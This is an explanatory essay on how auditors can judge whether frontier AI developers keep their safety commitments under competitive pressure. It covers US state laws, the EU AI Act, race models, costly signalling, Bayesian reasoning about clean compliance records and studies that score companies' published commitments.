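# Compliance Records and Safety Culture as Evidence About AI Developers Under Competitive Pressure

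## What an auditor of an AI developer is asked to judge

For each criterion (a law, a rule or a promise), an auditor gathers evidence of what an organisation did and judges whether it met the criterion, missed it, or left too little evidence to tell. Accountants have long done this with company books. Lawmakers and researchers are now trying to do it with frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They want to know whether these companies keep to their safety and ethics standards, especially when rushing to release a model before a rival does.

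Some criteria are easy to judge. *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature's law on frontier AI, requires a developer to publish a report on a new model no later than its release. An auditor can check this by comparing two public dates, and anyone else could reach the same finding. The law also requires the largest developers to describe how they review their safeguards when they decide to release a model, and then to do what they described. This is harder to judge, because an auditor has to find out whether executives weighed the test results before they approved the launch or signed a form afterwards. That takes minutes, drafts, messages and interviews, and two competent auditors could draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

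### Testing a model, reading a document, auditing a company

People use the word "audit" for almost any outside look at an AI company, but the work involved varies widely. Someone who tests a model runs it and records, for example, whether it gives useful help with a pathogen or finds a working attack on a piece of software. The result holds for that version of the model under those conditions. Someone who reviews a document reads what the company has published, such as a safety framework or a system card. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them, while a system card reports the safety tests on a particular model. The reader learns what the company promised or reported, but has to trust that it kept its promises and reported accurately.

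An audit is an independent check of a company's claims and practices against stated criteria, using non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it in much the same way and says that an audit can involve both verification and evaluation. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a claim about the amount of computing power used in a training run. An auditor doing an evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. How far anyone should rely on an audit depends on how much access the auditor had and how thoroughly they checked, which the paper grades in assurance levels.

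They also argue for auditing the whole company. A model can pass every test and still do harm if thieves copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or if staff use a stronger, unreleased version internally, where no outside tester sees it. The people who run the tests also work for people with launch dates to meet. Brundage and colleagues point to internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early, which no test of the finished model would reveal.

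*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) is about reviews in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. Whether the framework is any good is assessed in a separate adequacy review. A company can do well on one and badly on the other. Readers of a headline announcing that a company had "passed an independent audit" could not tell which kind of review took place.

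### The record and the culture

A company's compliance record is a dated history of commitments kept, missed, disputed or changed. An auditor compiles it by checking every commitment the company has made against what the company did. A commitment here is a specific promise, voluntary or legally binding, that someone can check in this way. "We take safety seriously" is not a commitment, because nothing the company might do would clearly break it.

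A compliance record covers what a company has already done. An auditor usually also wants some idea of how the company will act in future situations that no rule covers. AI developers meet many of these because new models keep turning out to do things that earlier ones could not. To judge this, people look at safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how members of an organisation act when safety conflicts with other goals. The term spread from the nuclear industry after the Chernobyl accident of 1986.

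Culture is hard to observe. Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained why in *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (1985) by dividing it into three layers. The top layer consists of visible artefacts, such as the framework on the website, the sign-off form and the safety team's place on the organisation chart. The middle layer consists of the values that people state. The bottom layer consists of working assumptions that staff take so much for granted that they rarely put them into words. Staff mostly pick up these assumptions by watching what happens to colleagues.

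Suppose a company has promised to test before release whether each new model can help with biological weapons. Two days before a launch, an engineer notices that the tests ran on a three-week-old version of the model and that later training may have changed the answers. The company has a safety framework, a test report and a signature, but the framework has no rule on how old the tested version may be. Everyone from the chief executive down would sincerely say that safety comes first. What the engineer does depends on whether staff have learned that the company delays launches when someone finds a problem. If they have, the engineer speaks up and the company reruns the tests. If not, the engineer files a ticket for next quarter, though on paper the company has kept its promise either way.

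A company's culture can also be better than its stated commitments. A company with a thin, badly drafted framework may employ people who would readily stop a launch, and an auditor who reads only its documents will rate it too low. Documents are decent evidence of the artefacts and the stated values, but to learn the working assumptions, an auditor has to find occasions when safety conflicted with the schedule and see which the company put first.

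### The criteria available in late 2026

The oldest criteria are the companies' own safety frameworks. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy, Google its Frontier Safety Framework, and xAI its Risk Management Framework. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes their common design, in which a company defines risk thresholds, measures its models against them, and promises particular safeguards once a model crosses one. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, the major US developers promised governments to maintain and follow such frameworks. The promises were voluntary, and each company judged its own performance.

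State laws have since made part of this a legal duty. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places the most duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten topics, including its risk thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its own models internally. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. It may not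 make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

Much of an auditor's difficulty under this law comes from its requirement that the framework describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. The company must have thresholds, but the California Legislature let the company decide where to set them. It must also describe its approach to using third parties, even if that approach is to use hardly any.

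New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeats most of the Californian wording. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten topics, which gives an auditor somewhat more to judge the developer against. The developer must report an incident within 72 hours to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. That office can make rules under the Act and consider further reporting and publication requirements, so New York can tighten some requirements without passing another statute.

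Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes the state as the first to mandate independent audits of frontier AI developers. Campaigners had also pushed for compulsory audits in California and New York, but neither state's final law included them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

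The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge of compliance have the power to do the job. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

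The Act limits what the first audits can show in two ways. The duty to have a framework also starts on 1 January 2028, a year after other parts of the Act, so the first auditors will have no previous year under an Illinois framework to review. And the audit covers only the section on frameworks and transparency, so it does not include incident reporting, which is in a different section.

The rules on who may audit AI developers are still unsettled. The Transparency Coalition reports in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that California passed two further bills in 2026, one to convene working groups on standards for auditing bodies and one to create a register of AI auditors and bar anyone not on it. Virginia ordered a study of licensing. The Coalition is a campaign group that advised on some of these measures, so it has an interest in their success.

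In the European Union, the AI Act sets the legal duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to meet them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may also show by other means that they comply with the Act. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of its *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers the most advanced models. Tech Policy Press, in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X, which shares an owner with xAI, signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

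Signatories to the Code take on more than California requires. Their frameworks must be "state-of-the-art", and their risk tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. They must allow a safety margin and may release a model only after determining that its risks are acceptable. At least once a year, they must assess whether the framework is adequate and whether they have followed it, including any lapses and the reasons for them. One measure in the Code also concerns risk culture. But each company sets its own tiers and does its own yearly assessment, and it needs outside assurance only "as appropriate".

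The European Commission started enforcing AI Act rules on 2 August 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which also describes a confidential channel through which people who work with AI developers can report violations. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code. It is less clear whether the office has the staff to use these powers. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff, and to pay and recruit very differently from its usual practice.

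| Criteria | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own framework, with no law behind it | The company | The company | None in law |
| California SB 53 | The legislature lists topics; the company supplies the content | The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports; the Attorney General can sue; no compulsory audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
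| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California, but "in detail" | An office in the Department of Financial Services reviews incident reports; the Attorney General can sue; no compulsory audit | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois SB 315, with audits from January 2028 | As in California | An independent auditor, whom the company hires each year; the Attorney General can sue | As in New York; skipping the audit is itself a violation |
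| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | EU lawmakers set the duties and independent experts led the drafting of the Code; the company sets its own risk tiers | The company, once a year; the AI Office can investigate | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The gap between the penalties is larger than it looks in the table. For a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, a 3 per cent fine is $600 million, while a single American fine of $1 million equals 26 minutes of revenue. Violations can add up, and a public lawsuit would hurt in other ways, but no finance department would delay a major launch to avoid the American fine alone.

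The state laws also cover less than most people mean by safety and ethics. Their frameworks concern catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only harm that results from the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes without human oversight, or escaping control. It excludes a chatbot that harms one user. To judge such conduct, an auditor needs to use another law or one of the company's own promises as the criterion. European rules cover somewhat more, since the European Commission includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address.

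### When the company writes its own standard

In every row of the table, the company decides where "too dangerous" begins. This is the main weakness of the current criteria, because a finding that a company complied fully with its document means very little if the document is undemanding.

Gallagher, who draws on the work of the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, gives the example of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic published it shortly before SB 53 took effect, to satisfy the law. By her account, the framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the company's separate and more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. She argues that an auditor who checked Anthropic against the framework would probably find that it had complied, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to pass.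 The motive is her inference, but the auditor's finding would be the same without it. Any company that faces a penalty for breaking its own framework has a legal reason to promise less in it, and lawyers would advise this whatever the company's intentions. California also lets a company rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change.

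She prefers a comparison with accounting. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a non-profit overseen by a federal regulator, writes the rules for company accounts, and few people think a listed company should write the rules for its own audit. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a similar system for AI, which does not yet exist, in which government would set the outcomes and licensed private bodies would compete to develop the technical methods.

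There is a serious case for leaving the content open. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind SB 53. If policymakers act before there is much evidence, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies verify their claims. The rules can become firmer as the evidence comes in. Gallagher reports a blunter version of the argument from Dean Ball, a policy writer who has since joined OpenAI. Ball argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead.

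The EU AI Act provides some evidence for this view. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The experts who drafted the safety chapter assumed that between 5 and 15 companies would be subject to those duties. About a year after the Act passed, they warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

That is a good reason to keep technical numbers out of statutes, as Gallagher concedes to Ball, but a weaker reason to let each company pick its own. A specialist board revises accounting rules without an act of Congress, and a board for AI could presumably move as fast as its members were willing to work. The disagreement is about whether anyone outside the companies yet knows enough to serve on such a board. In the meantime, verification is weak in California, where the state relies largely on what developers, their employees and members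 of the public choose or are required to submit. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves think the state will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

An auditor can begin work before that dispute is resolved. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to measure companies against regulations and the industry's best practice as well as the companies' own policies, and to choose their own metrics where a company's selection looks self-serving. The Illinois statute requires only a check against the company's own policies. An auditor doing that check could usefully also report whether any conduct worth worrying about would have violated those policies.

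## Why competition strains safety commitments and how much a clean record proves

Most of the time, a developer can easily keep its safety commitments. This becomes harder when a safety test runs late and a rival is about to release a model. Researchers have used models of a race to explain why a company can break its commitments in this situation even if all its staff care about safety. If nobody has ever caught a company breaking a commitment, an auditor still has to decide how much that proves.

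### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad for the team as a disaster.

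If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that trims its precautions by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster, so it loses ε/n. The team stops benefiting from further trimming when the gain equals the loss, at a safety level of s = µ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the team stays at full safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

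As the number of teams (n) grows, each team is less likely to win without cutting corners, so it has less to lose by cutting them, and safety (s) falls. Safety rises when skill counts for more relative to shortcuts (a higher µ).

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. For µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these results:

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
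|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e, where Δ is the leader's margin over the runner-up | 42% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous here because teams can use it to judge when a shortcut would help them win. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that knows its lead is small takes risks to keep it. Less enmity makes the race much safer. With five teams and no information, halving enmity (e) cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, it reduces the danger by making a weak, risk-taking team less likely to win.

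These results depend heavily on the set-up. Teams compete in one race for one prize, each team chooses its precautions once, and every precaution slows a team down. The set-up also leaves out customers, courts and regulators. Real developers release several models a year, and the runner-up still earns a large income. The 42% figure is therefore not a real-world estimate, though developers would still have a basic incentive to trim precautions if the prize were less extreme.

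Later models include that incentive but lead to different results. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence. When the same resources are split among more firms, more of them go to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they find, every firm races even though each expects racing to leave it worse off overall.

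*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. A safety threshold advances steadily, and whenever the leading firm is beyond it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If that risk is low, only racing is stable. If it is high, the firms hold back out of self-interest, and in between either outcome can last. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal progress for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Secrecy has the opposite effect in the 2013 model, where firms cannot respond to each other at all. This difference matters to an auditor because the 2013 model can support a case for keeping safety information from rivals, and the 2026 model a case for disclosing it. The 2026 model looks closer to an industry in which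 companies release AI systems every few months and react to each other's releases.

### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online and had each of them play a company. In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more each round, 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, and whoever was ahead when it ended won 100 units, worth £2. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

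In a nine-round game with the 60% maximum, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each, and two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 27 each. But a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who never does can expect about 103. Choosing Unsafe even once is therefore very tempting, and it gives the rival a reason to do the same.

The 338 participants in the main analysis chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%, contrary to the researchers' preregistered prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%. An evolutionary model of the game, in which successful strategies spread, predicts Unsafe play of 99%, 98% and 2% at the three levels. People responded far more to their rival's last move than to the risk level. In one version of the analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe more than doubled after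 a rival's Unsafe move. In another version, which gave each pair its own baseline, the link was weaker and just short of statistical significance.

The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. The effect appears after rounds in which both players chose Safe, and it is statistically significant only when the researchers also control for each player's first move. They found all these patterns after their registered predictions had failed. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have played without one. Competing for a £2 prize is also very different from competing to launch a product.

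*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared the human data with language models playing the same game. The models' average rates of Unsafe play over the first five rounds ranged from 17% to 83%. These rates are weak evidence about companies, especially since one small model that the researchers checked closely could recite the rules but often lost track of the score. The human results are more useful. Winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. This gap is partly built into the game, since Unsafe is faster. But if shortcuts also save time in real development, companies that took them will be overrepresented among the leaders.

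### Drift and deliberate breach

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, thought that organisations often reach a dangerously low level of safety without anybody choosing it, whereas in the race models somebody chooses the level. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as movement inside a space with three edges. Crossing them means bankruptcy, more work than staff can bear, or an accident. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do the job to avoid overload. Both pressures move daily practice towards the third edge.

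People get little warning as they approach the limit of safe operation, because hazardous systems have several layers of protection. An AI developer might test a model before release, filter dangerous requests, monitor its use and ban abusive accounts. If a team skimps on one layer, usually nothing happens, because the others hold. The team concludes that the step was unnecessary, while other teams may be concluding the same about theirs. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Staff in separate departments had made their own decisions about loading, passenger numbers, schedules and docking, and none of them could easily see how those decisions combined.

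He drew his evidence largely from accident investigations, which leave out organisations that drifted and then pulled back. His model therefore explains how a disaster can build up, but not how often drift ends in one. It also assumes that experts can locate the edge. In AI, the thresholds in a company's safety framework are its own guess at where the edge is.

Gradual drift and deliberate breach leave different evidence. Suppose the company in the earlier example gave its biological-weapons testers six weeks for one model, four for the next and nine days for the third. A manager had a sensible reason each time, and nobody decided that nine days was enough. Suppose instead that the chief executive hears on Monday that testing needs two more weeks, and orders the launch for Thursday anyway. In that case one person made the decision on a particular day, and somebody probably objected. An auditor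 would look for messages from that week, a late change in who signs off, or a meeting with no minutes.

Auditors need to search for drift differently. Staff rarely hide it, because they regard it as the normal way to work, and they may describe it openly in an interview. Sociologists call a closely related process the normalisation of deviance. The evidence is in figures that nobody has compared across releases: days of testing, number of waivers and number of testers. An auditor who examines only one launch may find it much like the previous one and miss the trend. If somebody warned the executives about the trend in writing and they did nothing, the drift starts to look like a deliberate breach.

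A single departure from written procedure proves very little. Rasmussen observed that workers almost never follow rules to the letter, which is why doing so can serve as a form of strike. After an accident, an investigator can nearly always find somebody who broke a rule by following normal practice. Rasmussen thought campaigns for safety culture could push work back from the limits of safe operation, but only for as long as somebody kept them up. He had more hope for making those limits visible to the people working near them.

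### Cheap promises and costly ones

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and is not bound by it. Developers will say that safety comes first whether or not they intend to delay unsafe launches. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how easily somebody can send a signal without doing what it stands for. A published framework is fairly easy to fake in this sense, much easier than a cancelled launch.

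A costly signal has a price. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, divides such signals into four kinds:

- Tying hands means making a public promise that would be embarrassing or expensive to break, such as a promise to test every model.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start, as when a company builds a testing facility.
- Instalment costs fall due later and keep coming, for example under a continuing verification scheme.
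- Reducible costs are paid up front, but the company can earn them back through its later conduct. CSET gives investment in more interpretable models as an example.

A costly signal is informative only if it would cost an unreliable company more than a reliable one. A testing facility may not meet this condition, because an unreliable company may be just as able to afford one and will build it if that helps to win customers or calm regulators.

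*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) models a version of this problem for states. One country promises not to use powerful AI against a rival and incurs a penalty m if it breaks the promise. An aggressive government would gain V by breaking it. If m is at least as large as V, even an aggressive government keeps the promise. If m is smaller, it makes the same promise a well-meaning government would, waits until it is strong enough, and then breaks it. In the basic version of the game, there is no outcome in which only the well-meaning government makes the promise.

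The same comparison applies to a company deciding whether to delay a launch. The American fines are too small to make it delay. A large enough penalty will, but it will also make reliable and unreliable companies behave alike, so an auditor learns little about which kind this one is. The most informative commitments are those a company kept even though it could have profited from breaking them.

### Calculating what a clean record adds

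Bayes' rule shows how far such cases should move an auditor. Let p be the probability, before looking at the record, that a developer is the kind that keeps costly commitments. Let b be the chance that an unreliable developer breaks a commitment when keeping it would be costly, and d the chance that somebody detects the breach. An unreliable developer then gets through one costly test with a clean record with probability 1 − bd, and through k of them with probability (1 − bd)^k. A reliable developer always has a clean record. After k costly tests and no detected breach, the probability that the developer is reliable is

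p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − bd)^k).

Take p = 0.5 and b = 0.6 as an illustration. The table shows the result for different levels of detection.

| Costly tests so far (k) | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.97 | more than 0.99 |

Ten clean tests with poor detection are slightly weaker evidence than two clean tests with a moderate chance of detection, which is a strong reason to give auditors access to internal records. Before any tests, this developer has a 30% chance of breaking its next costly commitment. After two clean tests, the chance falls to about 20% if d = 0.5 and about 10% if d = 0.9.

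Releases on which compliance required no sacrifice do not count towards k. If a company has released forty models and the safety tests finished comfortably early for thirty-eight of them, k is 2. This is a little unfair to good planners. A company that allows plenty of time for testing will seldom have to sacrifice anything to comply, so its k will stay low because it is well run. An auditor can give credit for the planning, but still will not have seen what the company does when the plan fails.

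The formula also treats each test as independent, so it overstates how much a long clean record proves. Suppose that half of unreliable developers hide breaches well (d = 0.1) and half hide them badly (d = 0.9). The average d is still 0.5, but ten clean tests bring the probability to only 0.79, compared with 0.97 in the table. Most of the unreliable developers that pass ten tests are good at hiding breaches, and an eleventh test of the same kind would be unlikely to catch them. The auditor would learn more from a different kind of test, such as interviewing former staff instead of reading more sign-off forms.

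A detected breach should change the auditor's estimate much more than a clean test does. But the current formula reduces the probability of reliability to zero after a single breach, which is too harsh because careful companies make mistakes and accusers are sometimes wrong. Suppose instead that a reliable developer has a 5% chance of an apparent breach on each costly test. Starting from a probability of 0.5, with d = 0.5, one apparent breach lowers it to 0.14 and one clean test raises it to 0.58.

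### When the company or the stakes change

All this assumes that a developer's character stays the same. It can change when the people who make the decisions leave or their aims change, which Patell and Guest call a "type shift". This can happen at an AI company when it replaces its chief executive, takes on large debts or prepares to sell shares to the public. Suppose an auditor puts the probability that a company is reliable at 0.83, then judges that new leadership has a one-in-ten chance of making a reliable company unreliable. The probability falls to about 0.75, even though no one has broken a promise. Gradual drift can have the same effect with no event to mark it, so recent tests deserve more weight than old ones.

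Patell and Guest also worry about a "power shift", in which the prize grows until past restraint is little evidence of future restraint. A company that accepted a week's delay to a minor product has shown how it behaves when little is at stake. If unreliable developers would break such a small commitment only one time in ten, then even ten clean tests with d = 0.5 raise the probability that a developer is reliable from 0.5 to just 0.63. An auditor should record what the company gave up at the time to keep each commitment. That information matters in cases such as Anthropic's later change to its promise to pause development.

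Competition does not always make AI less safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome, and that any effect on safety has to be shown for the particular setting. A bank or hospital may well choose a supplier because its models fail less often. However, customers mostly reward the safety they can see. A hospital will notice if a model invents drug doses, but it cannot easily tell whether the developer tested properly whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. A failure there would mostly harm people who never bought the product.

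Where courts or customers do punish shortcuts, b falls, because even an unreliable developer does better by complying. Its conduct improves, but its clean record is weaker evidence of its character. This is a good trade for a regulator as long as the penalties stay in place.

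## Scoring companies on what they publish

An auditor with no inside access can begin a compliance record by reading what companies have published. Several research groups have done this on a large scale, using policies, system cards and blog posts to score and rank companies. What a score measures depends on which documents the researchers read, what standard they applied, and how they treated a company that had published nothing on a subject.

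### Promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 companies signed eight voluntary commitments with the White House, such as testing models, guarding their weights and labelling AI-generated images. Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what all 16 had published by 31 December 2024. The White House had not specified how to judge whether a company had met the commitments, so the researchers broke them into 30 indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text, and scored every company 1 or 0 on each. They counted only what the companies themselves had released, not leaks or news reports.

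Scores averaged about 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which they would have done anyway to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. The companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% and a score of zero for 11 companies.

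These figures are less firm than they look. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people awarding points at random on yes-or-no questions, at the same overall rate, would agree about half the time, so the actual agreement was roughly midway between chance and perfect. A single company's score can also change an average substantially. Palantir is one of the 11 companies that scored zero on weight security, but it has full marks in the tables of the paper's longer version, which raises the average from 17% to 23%.

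Vague promises caused much of the disagreement. The companies had promised to "protect children", for example, without saying how. Wang and colleagues gave Meta that point for working with two child-protection organisations, although they note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Their rule was to credit a helpful step even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere.

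The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Part of this gap is circular, because the researchers accepted membership as evidence for two of the 30 indicators. That could account for up to 7 of the 34 percentage points. The rest may reflect better practice, better documentation or both.

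### How one promise becomes a score

One of the White House commitments includes "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". To score companies on it, the researchers searched each company's documents by hand and with a script that queried Perplexity, an AI search engine. They looked for a statement about the company's most advanced model, and each scorer had to supply a source and a quotation.

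OpenAI and Microsoft got a 1 because both had described a secure research environment and a system for controlling access. Anthropic got a 0. It discussed tools for managing access in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but did not specifically say there that it restricted access to the weights. Amazon also got a 0, because the researchers found nothing relevant.

Amazon's zero could mean that too many of its staff have access to the weights. It could also mean that Amazon restricts access tightly but withholds the details to avoid helping thieves, or that it published a description which the search missed. The score does not distinguish between these cases, or between Amazon's silence and Anthropic's incomplete statement. It also does not show that a company broke a promise, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. An auditor would record "too little evidence to tell"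 for both companies and then ask for the list of people with access.

Anyone who wants to give a company a single score has to decide how to count the promises on which it publishes no evidence. Suppose two companies have each made ten promises. Company A publishes evidence on all ten, which shows that it kept seven. Company B publishes evidence on only five, of which it kept four.

| How the scorer treats silence | Company A | Company B |
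|---|---|---|
| As a broken promise | 70% | 40% |
| As missing data, left out of the average | 70% | 80% |
| As a kept promise | 70% | 90% |

Company A ranks first only if silence counts as failure. That rule is unfair to companies with good reasons for secrecy and favours those with the resources to write a lot. Leaving silent items out rewards companies for publishing only their successes. Counting silence as success is worse, since a company could then score 100% by publishing nothing. The most accurate way to report B's score is as a range, from 40% to 90%, but that range is too wide to use in a ranking. The same method gives a range from 17% to 100% for the White House promise about model weight security.

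Wang and colleagues counted non-disclosure as failure and gave a reasonable defence of it. The companies had made their promises in public and said they favoured transparency, and each could raise its score by publishing more. This makes sense as a way of pressing companies to disclose, but it causes problems when readers take the score as a measure of conduct.

Scorers must also decide how to score a promise that does not apply to a company. Anthropic makes no audio or image models, so the researchers gave it all four points for labelling such content. Without those four indicators, its score falls from 80% to 77%, the same as Google's, which does make such models. The average for labelling was 92% across all companies and 84% among the eight to which the promise applied.

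### Grading the safety frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, assessed only safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 frameworks that companies had published after the AI Seoul Summit. They based their 65 criteria on standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

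Each criterion gets a mark from 0% to 100%. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0%, a bare mention gets 10%, and limited information gets 25%. A decent account with important gaps gets 50%, and a thorough one gets 75% or more. Commitments worded as "we may consider" get lower marks than those worded as "we will". The researchers weighted the criteria by how much they thought each one mattered. They published a quotation and their reasoning for all 780 marks, so a company or an auditor who disagrees with a mark can find the exact point of disagreement.

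Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are low, but the standard is deliberately high and older industries took decades to reach it, so 34% does not mean that Anthropic does a third of what it should. A framework that combined the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54%. That figure is more informative, because some AI company has already put each practice behind it in writing.

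Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit, and all 12 scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. G42, based in Abu Dhabi, scored highest on outside audits, with 90% for promising one every year. Anthropic scored 75% for a roughly annual review that covers only whether the company followed its procedures. G42 came third overall, and the paper discloses that SaferAI had helped it write its framework.

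The researchers also graded each framework's content on risk culture, and 8 of the 12 scored 10% or lower. Nvidia did best, with 75%, for describing regular safety drills and risk-aware habits in its engineers' daily work. Anthropic got 50% for mandatory information security training. xAI also got 50%, partly for writing that it might survey employees about where AI is heading.

In Schein's terms, these marks cover stated values and a few visible artefacts, not working assumptions. A company could gain marks by adding a paragraph on drills it seldom holds. Still, the low scores show that most companies had promised nothing about culture that an auditor could later check. Nvidia's drills are an exception because they should leave dates and attendance lists to check.

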